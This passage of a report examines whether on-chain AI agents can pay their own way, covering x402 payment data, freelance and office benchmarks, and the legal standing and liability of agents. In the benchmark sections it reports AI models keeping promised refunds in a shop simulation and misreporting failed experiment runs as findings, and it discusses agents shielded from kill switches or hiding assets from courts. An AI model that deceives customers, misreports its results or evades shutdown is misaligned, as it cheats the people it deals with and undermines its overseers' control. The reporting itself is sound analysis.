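This evidence doesn't rule out real demand. A payment for a useful web search and a payment between an operator's own wallets look the same on the blockchain, so the count includes both. Better evidence would show that the money reached somebody the payer doesn't control, or that the seller delivered something.

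Data companies can hide the problem by labelling payments automatically. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the documentation for a widely used set of blockchain data, classifies payments over x402 and a rival protocol as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence. The label is based on the protocol, so a payment from a wallet to itself would presumably get it too.

### What sellers earn

In June 2026, the Bazaar listed 25,163 services on Base. These services shared only 811 payment addresses, because two operators had filled more than three quarters of the directory with near-identical listings. Together, those two operators had earned about $2,234. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had received an x402 payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

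The median lifetime revenue of the 624 was $3.96, enough to run MiniMax's M2.5 model for just under four hours. Many of the advertised services may not be running. Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 web hosts behind the listings, and only 474 replied with a request for payment. They sent a single simple request to each, so a few working services may have failed the test.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) covers all recipients on Base, listed or not. The median of the 54,383 sellers earned $2.50 in August. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers received anything in August.

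That figure is less bleak than it seems, because most of these addresses had received only a few payments to begin with:

| Payments received in July | Sellers | Share still receiving payments in August |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 79,301 | 4.6% |
| 10 to 99 | 985 | 71.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 261 | 91.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 95 | 96.8% |

Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted about 1,340 sellers that received at least ten payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still in business in August. Some are probably ordinary shops, because the count includes any USDC payment with a signed authorisation. A seller with many payments may also have only one customer. On Base, Bitquery found one wallet that had paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days, almost three times a second, at about 0.7 cents each.

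### Who submits the payments

The protocol is open, but a few companies handle most of its payments. Coinbase's facilitator submitted 63.5 percent of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base. PayAI submitted 17.2 percent, Daydreams 8.6 percent, and the other 27 facilitators about a tenth combined. On Solana, a facilitator called Dexter handled 67.7 percent.

The concentration is easy to miss because a facilitator can spread its work over many addresses. Coinbase used 40 on Base. Bitquery found that 20 addresses submitted nine in ten payments on Base in the summer of 2026. The same wallet funded all 20 in nearly identical instalments, but Bitquery couldn't establish who owns the addresses.

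A few buyers and sellers also account for most of the payments on Base. Just 112 wallets made more than half of the payments, and three addresses received more than half. When Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets by operator, they found that three operators had made more than half of the payments.

Nobody knows what share of the independent sellers depends on Coinbase's facilitator, because 85 percent of the payments behind these percentages were fictitious or internal. Counting payments can also understate a facilitator's importance. Meridian submitted only 114,180 payments, but they were worth $3 million, or about $26 each.

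### How much of the trade comes from agents

A sale to an independent customer needn't involve an AI, because anyone can write a short script that pays over x402 and leaves the same record as an agent. TRM Labs therefore tried to distinguish agents from scripts.

Hodge started with all 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million, that known facilitators had submitted on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Hodge then excluded wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.62 million, about half the original value.

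TRM then applied two tests to the remaining payers. The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The strict test also requires that this pattern last for months and that the payer either has bought from more than one seller or appears in ERC-8004, the public registry for agents. Possible agents accounted for 7.5 percent of the money under the permissive test and 0.6 percent under the strict one.

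In dollars, that is between $154,000 and $1.9 million over about 16 months. Hodge also reports that agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. This monthly range is probably based on the strict test, because $154,000 over 16 months averages about $9,600 a month, while the permissive total averages about $120,000. The number of agents rose in the spring, peaked mid-year and then fell.

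Both tests could miss many real agents. TRM assumes that an agent tries different products at different prices, and Hodge concedes that this excludes an agent that buys the same one-cent price feed all day. The limit on average payments excludes an agent that makes a few large purchases, such as a month of server space, as a self-financing agent might well do. The strict test also misses agents that are only a few weeks old or that change wallets. Neither test covers sellers that settle payments without a facilitator, or agents that pay by card.

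The tests can also misclassify scripts as agents, because a script that buys model calls by the token pays varying amounts. The wallet that Bitquery found paying one address 13.2 million times paid 183,820 different prices. TRM's screen for bulk flows should remove that pair, but similar scripts with more counterparties could get through.

Some payments that Ling and colleagues call internal also pass TRM's screens. lnpay's main address, for example, has 337 paying wallets, well above the required ten different buyers. This may help explain why the $25.62 million that passed the screens exceeds the $20.3 million that Ling and colleagues give as the maximum for independent trade on Base, although TRM also covers two more networks and a longer period.

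### Registered agents and their wallets

Far more agents have registered than appear to buy or sell anything. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities in the ERC-8004 registries of 26 networks on 3 August 2026, and 16,892 wallets that had bought something over x402 on Base in the previous 30 days.

Agents are mostly registered on one blockchain and used on another. BNB Smart Chain has 62 percent of the identities but only 2 percent of the feedback that clients leave about agents, or about one entry for every 20 agents. Base has 10.5 percent of the identities and 79 percent of the feedback, or ten entries per agent. Anyone can register an identity or leave feedback, so neither number shows how many agents are at work.

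To find out what registered agents do, the researchers looked at the 20,922 that offer a service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. They drew a random sample from the three networks with the most such agents, Celo, Base and BNB Smart Chain, and traced it to 605 wallets.

Between 1 January and 1 August 2026, 445 of the 605 wallets sent at least one successful transaction. On BNB Smart Chain 91 percent did, on Base 85 percent and on Celo only 40 percent, though the active wallets on Celo were the busiest, with about 500 transactions each. Altogether the wallets sent 87,359 transactions:

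| Type of transaction | Share |
|---|---|
| Trades on decentralised exchanges | 15.0% |
| Token transfers | 12.0% |
| Transfers of a network's own currency | 11.2% |
| Permissions for a contract to spend tokens | 9.3% |
| Lending and other identified types | 0.5% |
| Contract calls that the researchers couldn't classify | 52.0% |

Trading and moving tokens therefore dominate the identifiable activity, even though the sample consists of agents that advertise a service. The agents may still be selling services, because Jin and colleagues counted only transactions that a wallet sent, which excludes incoming payments. The count also excludes most purchases over x402, because the facilitator sends those to the blockchain.

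Jin and colleagues also note that a transaction from one of these wallets doesn't prove that an agent started it. When an identity had no separate agent wallet, they used the owner's address, so a person may have made some of the trades.

Their count of x402 payments on Base is more recent than Ling and colleagues'. In 30 days they found 11.64 million payments worth a total of $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents each. There were 84,314 sellers, five for every buyer. They take this as a sign of a broad market on the selling side, but Bitquery's figures suggest that most of these sellers received a handful of payments and then disappeared.

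The pair of wallets that Bitquery found began trading in mid-July. If it traded at a steady pace and its payments went through facilitators that Jin and colleagues track, it made about two fifths of the 11.64 million payments.

### A more favourable reading

Chainalysis sees the market as maturing. According to Grigera Naón's description of its October 2026 report, the company counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87 percent were for less than 10 cents. Eric Jardine, the company's head of research, expects exponential growth because each new user makes the network more attractive to others.

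Chainalysis also found that the median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Around 90 percent of the active wallets that qualified for the comparison received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71 percent a year earlier. Chainalysis concludes that developers have moved from experiments to regular use.

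These are better measures than a raw count, but the results could mean either that developers have come to depend on paying agents or that operators have become better at running groups of linked wallets. Ling and colleagues describe one operator that funded a wallet and got the money back 16 seconds later. Such a wallet spends quickly and needs frequent deposits. The findings would be more convincing if Chainalysis had first excluded linked wallets, but Grigera Naón doesn't mention that it did.

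The forecast of exponential growth also conflicts with Chainalysis's own earlier findings. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that Chainalysis had counted over 100 million payments on Base within about three quarters, and that growth had slowed by early 2026.

### Why the estimates differ

Published figures for this market range from thousands of dollars a month to billions. Levine gives three figures for the same 30 days. The protocol's website reported $24 million in payments by agents, while data from the company Allium showed about $3 million. An analyst at another data company, Artemis, removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles, which left $1.6 million. Levine, who invests in the industry, calls most of the numbers in circulation noise but expects the market to grow once agents become the default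 buyers.

The table converts these and other estimates to a monthly average.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | All USDC payments with a signed authorisation on five networks | August 2026 | $2.59 billion |
| Levine | The protocol website's figure | 30 days | $24 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Payments through listed facilitators on Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | $4.7 million |
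| Hodge | Payments through known facilitators on three networks | From May 2025 | $3.3 million |
| Levine | Allium's data | Same 30 days | $3 million |
| Hodge | The same three networks, after three screens | From May 2025 | $1.6 million |
| Levine | Artemis's figure, without circular payments | Same 30 days | $1.6 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Unattributed payments only | September 2025 to June 2026 | $1.4 million |
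| Jin and colleagues | Payments through known facilitators on Base | 30 days to early August 2026 | $0.64 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Unattributed payments to listed sellers | September 2025 to June 2026 | $20,000 |
| Hodge | Payers that look like agents | 2026 | $5,000 to $11,000 |

The choice of networks and payment types explains the largest gap. Signed authorisations are older than x402, and many other services use them. On the Arbitrum network, a single contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains accounts for 88 percent of Bitquery's $2.59 billion. On Base alone, Bitquery's total for August is $35.9 million, far above the $0.64 million that Jin and colleagues found for a slightly earlier month. Bitquery includes shop checkouts and other payments that don't come through a known x402 facilitator.

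The period measured matters almost as much. Payments on Base averaged more than two million a day in November 2025, when the three wallets were paying themselves, but about 145,500 a day in the first half of 2026. An average that includes autumn 2025 will therefore overstate the size of the market in spring 2026.

Filters account for most of the remaining difference between the figures. Three of the filtered figures fall between $1.4 million and $1.6 million, although the researchers used different rules to remove suspicious payments. That is mildly reassuring, but the agreement may be partly luck because the figures cover different networks and months. They also measure trade between apparently separate parties, whether or not the buyer is an agent, and only Hodge's last figure is specifically about agents.

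Other estimates of x402's total volume differ widely. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts adjusted volume since May 2025 at $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites the investment firm Keyrock's estimate of more than $73 million between May 2025 and April 2026, nearly five times as much.

Counts of payments also disagree. Chainalysis counted 138 million, barely more than the 136.7 million Ling and colleagues counted through 23 June, though Jin and colleagues found more than 11 million in one month that summer. Chainalysis must either count more narrowly or have stopped counting earlier than its date suggests.

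These figures leave out agents that pay in other ways. A rival to x402, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and the payment network Tempo, handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa. Agents probably spend much more by card or through ordinary accounts with model companies, but those purchases leave no public record.

### How many agents this market could support

An agent that runs all day on M2.5 spends $24 a day on its model, or $720 in a 30-day month. The agents that TRM identified spend a total of $5,000 to $11,000 a month. If all of that went to sellers of this kind, it would cover the model costs of about 7 to 15 of them, with nothing left for servers or data.

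Other assumptions give a larger number of agents. An agent that runs its model only for paid jobs needs about 60 sales a day at 5.5 cents, or $99 a month, to cover its costs, including its server and data. The same money could support 50 to 110 such agents. By TRM's permissive test, agents spend about $120,000 a month, enough to support about 170 agents that run all day.

Agents can also sell to people and to ordinary software. The $1.6 million a month that passed TRM's screens would cover the model costs of about 2,200 agents running all day. However, much of that money goes to companies like Firecrawl, which have staff and other customers, and an agent would have to compete with them for it.

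Earnings are also uneven across sellers. Of the 624 listed addresses that had ever received a payment, only 97 had earned $100 or more in total, and $100 would pay for about four days of model use by an agent that runs all day. A market with enough total revenue to support 15 agents may therefore support only one or two, with the rest earning a few dollars each.

Agents can't cover their model costs by selling services only to one another. If 15 agents do this and each spends $24 a day on its model, $360 leaves the group every day, and trade among them can't replace it. Somebody outside the group has to buy their services or add money to their wallets. The frequent deposits that Chainalysis found suggest that developers are mostly adding money, although some deposits may be money that an agent earned elsewhere.

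## How well AI agents earn money by working

On-chain agents may find few outside buyers either because they can't do work that people pay for or because they can't reach the people who would pay. Blockchain records don't show which explanation is right, because they include only completed sales. Tests of ordinary AI agents, most of which have no wallet, provide better evidence. In November 2026 the best model matched a paid professional on about two fifths of a set of real freelance projects, but on-chain agents earn far less than that result would suggest.

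### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a freelance project well enough for a paying client to accept it. As described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work alone. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

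The *Remote Labor Index* contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 41.3 percent, or about 99 of the 240 projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes this latest score from Anthropic's comparison, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent. The best score has doubled roughly every three months, which can't continue for long because the maximum is 100 percent.

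Part of the rise comes from better equipment. In the July tests, each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out. A self-financing agent would have to rent all this with its own money.

The test is strict in that a client might accept work below professional quality at a lower price, but lenient in that every project comes with a clear brief. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that high scores on such tasks don't mean AI can take over whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. That objection matters less for a self-financing agent, which could cover its costs with self-contained jobs if it got enough of them.

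### What an accepted project costs

If clients pay only for work they accept, an agent's income from successful projects has to cover the cost of the failed ones. The C_retry term in the break-even condition of Qu and colleagues represents this cost. An agent that spends c on each attempt and succeeds with probability p spends an average of c / p for each accepted project.

The Center for AI Safety limited each project's budget to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The table uses these limits as the cost of an attempt, with $150 assumed for Fable 5.2 as well. Many attempts cost less, so the figures in the last column are somewhat high.

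| Model | Share accepted | Cost per attempt | Cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $794 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $602 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $150 | $363 |

At the median price of $200, all four would lose money. Fable 5 would lose more per accepted project than Opus 4.8, although it succeeds almost twice as often. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

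Fable 5.2 could spend at most $82.60 per attempt and still break even at $200. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Reading five million tokens and writing one million would therefore cost $80, leaving at most $2.60 for software and servers.

Larger projects look more profitable. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the combined value of the projects at $144,000, or $600 each on average, though a few expensive projects raise that average. At $600 per project, Fable 5.2 would make $237 on each accepted project, while Fable 5 would lose $349. On this rough calculation, the leading model went from a clear loss to a possible profit between July and November 2026.

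An agent could also choose its projects. The Center found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that took humans longer, and may have been slightly more likely to. Longer projects usually pay more, so an agent with a fixed budget per attempt should prefer them. It should also avoid work that current models still fail at, such as transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, and choose the kinds of coding and digital art that they can finish in minutes but would take a person hours.

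An agent that chooses expensive projects needs a reserve. With a 41.3 percent chance of success each time, it has about a 7 percent chance of failing its first five attempts, which would cost it $750. The agents on build or die started with about $15 each and couldn't have paid for even one attempt at $150.

### Why agents misjudge their own work

When a client rejects a project, the agent can lose more than it spent on the attempt, because the client may demand a refund of a deposit or leave a bad review that deters other clients. The agent could avoid much of this loss by checking its work and sending only what is good enough, but current models are poor at judging their own work.

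The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. It was tuned to match human verdicts on older models, then applied to two newer ones, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The judge accepted 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's work, while human evaluators accepted 8.3 percent. Even if it approved every project the humans accepted, more than half of its approvals for Opus 4.8 were wrong, as were nearly two thirds of those for GPT-5.5.

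The judge failed because checking a design properly requires opening it in professional software and examining it as a client would, which is also hard for agents doing the work. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it built was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might pay, then ask for a refund after opening the model.

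The agent could hire a person to check its work. If a review costs $30 and an attempt with Fable 5.2 costs $80, the review raises the cost per accepted project from $194 to $266, which is more than the median client pays. The review would protect the agent's reputation but turn a small profit into a loss, unless the reviewer also helped fix the problems.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could take over tasks its staff do regularly. In February 2026, it tried tasks from the job of one researcher, Anson Ho, and the AI failed all of them. A larger test in October covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

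*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored AI models on Epoch's tasks by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. Each task had a list of requirements, and the score was the share that the AI met. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65 percent.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans. This bias would mislead an agent deciding whether to send something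 to a client.

Work that meets 82 percent of the requirements is worth less than 82 percent of a salary to an employer, because somebody still has to find and fix the rest, which can be difficult. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was studying. A reader who saw only the written results could easily have believed it.

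The November result is less discouraging than it sounds, for two reasons. First, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre. That standard is more relevant here than the one for employees, because an agent that sells its services is closer to a contractor. Second, Epoch had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and a test that drops the tasks models have mastered will keep showing failures.

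Once a model could do the charting task, Epoch partly automated the job itself and didn't need to hire an outside agent. Any customer with access to the same model can do this, so the market price of a task may fall sharply soon after agents can do it. An agent can still sell to customers who don't know how to use the model or don't want to.

### Shops run by AI

Running a business requires an agent to buy stock, set prices and deal with people over weeks or months. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in such roles, began with a simulation. In *Vending-Bench*, a February 2025 paper, its founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, while the one human who tried finished with $844. But even the best models had runs that collapsed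 after they misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one run, Claude decided that it had closed the business, mistook the continuing daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, consisting of a fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 report, says the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes below cost, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Staff also talked it into discounts, though they were nearly all of its customers.

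Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop's shelves for an hourly fee and acted as its wholesaler. Anthropic provided the premises, the model and many curious customers. The shop's loss of about $200 appears to exclude rent and computing costs, so it would have lost more if it had paid for them.

Results improved with newer models. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, shops in San Francisco, New York and London ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributes much of this to better tools and a rule that the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful because it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

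A similar shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* lost hundreds of dollars in the same month. Journalists set out to trick it and persuaded it to give away most of its goods, including a PlayStation. If an agent sells to strangers online, some of them will probably try to trick it too.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a later version of the simulation with about $8,000. This version covers a full year and also starts with $500. Andon Labs reports that the model earned the money partly through dishonesty, for example by promising a customer a refund and then keeping the money. This raised its balance in the simulation without any penalty, but a real shop could lose customers or face a complaint, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent would run a real business better.

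### Errors that build up

Long jobs are hard partly because an agent works from its own earlier output. Qu and colleagues point out that a small mistake or invented fact near the start can spread through every later step. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right and nothing corrects the errors, a job of 100 steps succeeds with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

and a job of 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9 percent brings the shorter job up to 90 percent and the longer one to 61 percent. Small improvements in a model can therefore greatly increase the length of job it can finish.

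Results from the Remote Labor Index don't fit this formula well, because projects that took people longer weren't harder for the AI. Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, and the hours a human needs don't reliably predict the number of steps an agent takes. The projects also come with everything the agent needs in one place.

Agents do much worse when they have to piece a job together from scattered records. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test by the company Artificial Analysis that imitates projects lasting several weeks. The agent works from thousands of files, such as emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. Fable 5, the best model in the test, met every requirement on only 3 percent of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half the requirements. Businesses accumulate records like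 these, with promises to customers in one place and supplier prices in another.

The size of an agent's worst mistakes matters as much to its finances as how many it makes. A shop that clears $10 a day loses 50 days of profit on a single $500 order of goods that nobody wants. An employer would absorb that loss and still pay the employee who caused it, but an agent with a small wallet may have to shut down.

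### What better models leave unsolved

Better models have already made lack of skill less of a limit, and this will probably continue. They deliver acceptable work more often, which lowers the cost of each successful job. They should also get better at checking their own work and refusing bad deals, although the office shops show that fixed rules can help as much as a smarter model.

The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure whether agents can find customers, because all 240 of its projects come from work that human freelancers had already done. Somebody had already found the client, agreed on a price and collected the files. According to The Decoder, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers. An agent without a legal identity can't pass that kind of verification in its own name.

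The on-chain agents with public accounts, such as Sami and those on build or die, often had no work to attempt. One accepted freelance project at the median price would pay about 50 times the total earnings of the median paid seller in Coinbase's directory. Skill may still explain part of this gap, since many of these agents offered simple data that buyers could get elsewhere.

Praise for the newest models also does not cover much of what selling involves. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. His definition explicitly excludes dealing with other people and with the physical world, but someone has to fill a shop's shelves, and freelancers need clients who will answer a message and trust a stranger with a deposit.

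In 2025, an agent with plenty of freelance clients would still have failed nearly all of their projects, so lack of skill was enough to explain why agents earned little. For an agent that can afford Fable 5.2, lack of skill now explains low earnings in only part of the market. A human owner could find the agent work in the rest by opening a freelance account and bringing in clients. The clients would then pay the owner, and the agent would depend on the owner to pass the money on.

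## Legal standing, responsibility and shutdown

A person who opens a freelance account for an agent provides legal standing as well as a verified name. The clients' payments legally belong to that person, who can sue a client who doesn't pay. An agent can't own the payments or sue. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) defines legal personhood as the capacity to bear rights and duties within a legal system. Companies have this capacity, but according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI or other autonomous system has it yet.

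### What an agent can't do in law

A private key gives an agent control of money but not ownership of it. If a thief empties the agent's wallet, its owner can sue to get the money back, but if the agent has no owner, there may be nobody with the right to sue.

*The Agent Economy* points out that an agent can't enter a binding agreement or open a bank account unless a legal entity sponsors it, so an agent on its own couldn't make a client pay $200 for a finished project. The paper instead proposes a smart contract that holds the payment and releases it on proof that the work is done. This suits computing tasks whose results code can check, but not a floor plan or a cartoon, because a smart contract can't determine whether the client ought to be satisfied.

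Lenders normally want collateral they can seize or a borrower they can sue. *The Agent Economy* suggests that agents could instead stake "reputation capital", a score based on past work that falls if they default. This deters default only if the reputation is worth more than the loan. An agent that makes a profit of $1 a day and would need three months to rebuild its record loses about $90 by defaulting, so it has little reason to repay $500. Lending contracts on blockchains don't require the borrower to be identified, but they usually require a deposit worth more than the loan, so they don't help an agent that needs its first $150 to attempt a freelance project.

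Governments have paid little attention to how AI agents' activity would be financed. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Financing the agentic economy* complains that Rachel Reeves, the British finance minister, ignored the question in a speech on speeding up AI adoption.

Insurance is a contract too, so an agent can't buy it in its own name. An owner can buy a policy, but the insurer has to estimate how often such agents cause losses and how large those losses are. Few agents have run long enough to provide a record.

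### Companies, councils and foundations

The usual way around these limits is to let people or a company hold the assets. Truth Terminal, the chatbot that received bitcoin from Marc Andreessen, is an example. According to All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, an undated secondary account, both the bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, and a group called the Truth Terminal council must approve withdrawals from its wallet. The wallet held about $37.5 million at the time, and Ayrey was planning a nonprofit to spend the money on the bot's stated aims, such as reforestation.

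EigenCloud complained that Ayrey had full control of the bot's machine, but that control let him change what the bot wrote without letting him spend its money alone. The arrangement that protects the money from Ayrey also keeps it from the bot. If Truth Terminal posts that it wants trees, the council can refuse. A nonprofit's directors would have to follow its founding documents and the law rather than the bot's posts, so the bot would be closer to an adviser than an owner. *The Agent Economy* similarly objects that shell companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries.

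Some lawyers think a company could do without the human director. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a 2016 argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that existing statutes would let a program direct a limited liability company, a common form of US business. The operating agreement, which sets the company's internal rules, could give legal effect to an algorithm's output. The argument depends on the wording of the statutes, which a court could read differently. A bank could also refuse to open an account for a company that has no human to identify.

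Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, may create a type of company run day to day by an AI agent. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a July proposal for this "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. In a supervised trial, the company could, at the agent's direction, hold and sell property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name. The proposal was written by Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, whose office would run the scheme, and John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, the firm building it. Stan points out that both have an interest in its success.

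An AIC would need one member, either a person or another company, so an agent with nobody behind it couldn't form one. The company, not the agent, would own the property. Banks, lenders and insurers could still refuse to serve it.

The plan already has critics in Washington. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The plan was still a proposal in mid-November, and *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) identified transparency as a major open question.

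### Who might answer for harm

Courts currently look for a person or company behind the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal refused to treat an airline's chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own statements. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge declined to dismiss a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The ruling didn't decide whether the developers were liable. In both cases, the company behind the chatbot was easy to identify.

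An on-chain agent can have more people behind it, each with a weaker connection to what it did. Suppose an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, use this scenario to show how such agents could cause harm. The victims might pursue any of the following:

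- **The operator** launched the agent, gave the instruction and probably expected the profits. This is the most natural target, provided the victims can find out who it is.
- **The developer** wrote the agent's program, but may have published it for anyone to use and never have heard of this agent.
- **The model company** supplied the text that led to the scheme, along with text for millions of other purposes.
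- **The host** rented out the machine. If the agent ran in sealed hardware, the host couldn't see what it was doing.
- **Token holders** may have profited. Those who only bought and sold the token had no control, but those who voted on the agent's code had some.

Hu and Rong argue that decentralised infrastructure spreads responsibility across designers, hosts, the people who govern the protocols and those who take part financially. Sealed hosts make responsibility even less clear, because the operator and the host can both plausibly argue that they could not change the program. Hu and colleagues add that protecting an agent from interference can increase the harm from flawed decisions, especially if the agent has no kill switch.

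But sealing also preserves evidence of which program was running and who could approve changes to it. If a single developer could approve changes, the claim that nobody could intervene is false. Responsibility is hardest to assign when many token holders share that power or nobody has it.

Claims that an agent is beyond its makers' control need checking. Hu and Rong write that even the people who deploy Spore.fun's agents can't unilaterally stop them, but their earlier field study of the project found that its developers had a kill switch.

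Financial regulation may also be difficult to apply to these agents. Allen and colleagues explain that since 2013, guidance from FinCEN, the US agency that combats money laundering, has distinguished ordinary users of cryptocurrency from businesses that exchange or administer it. Only the businesses count as money transmitters, so regulation applies mainly where people convert crypto into ordinary money. An agent that holds its own key and pays other agents directly may never convert its crypto.

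In 2019 FinCEN extended the category to anonymising mixers, services that obscure where crypto came from. This became the legal basis for the US case against Roman Storm over the mixer Tornado Cash, while Dutch prosecutors brought a parallel case against Alexey Pertsev. The argument is about keeping a service running, not writing its code. Allen and colleagues ask "who is the operator?" if an agent funds, launches and maintains a service itself.

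Lawmakers have not answered that question. Wu notes that regulators who wrote the rules for crypto didn't anticipate software that makes financial transactions without human involvement. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* reports that the European Union has withdrawn both a proposal for "electronic personhood" and its AI Liability Directive. It also finds that no current framework assigns liability when, for example, an agent votes in a DAO for a faulty contract upgrade that loses other people's money. *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that US state legislatures are debating whether an AI can own property, sue or be sued.

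### Limited personality and the liability shield

Qu and colleagues argue on practical grounds for giving some agents a limited legal status. Victims need a defendant that can hold assets and bear duties, and when a long-running agent has changed its own behaviour, its original author may be hard to identify or only loosely connected to the harm. Under their proposal, victims could sue the agent itself, courts could fine or restrain it, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. This status would not imply that the agent had rights like a human's.

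*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar entity, an "A-corp", which would hold an agent's assets separately from its owner's. Owners would want this protection because few will trust an agent with their whole bank account. An A-corp would also remove the need to decide what counts as one AI. If three copies of an agent act for the same A-corp, the A-corp is responsible for all of them, so the victim doesn't have to work out which copy did the damage.

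*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that allowing an AI to hold assets in its own name could improve safety by giving it a more stable incentive to behave well. It cites a pilot that made donations to a charity of Claude's choosing. Having a stake in its assets could also encourage an agent to hide them from a court.

The main objection is that the people who profit from an agent could use it to avoid liability. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which might arise under their own arrangement for passing an agent's surplus to its developer. If an agent keeps at most $1,000 in its wallet and has already sent its developer $40,000 when it causes a $50,000 loss, seizing the wallet would repay victims at most 2 percent of that loss.

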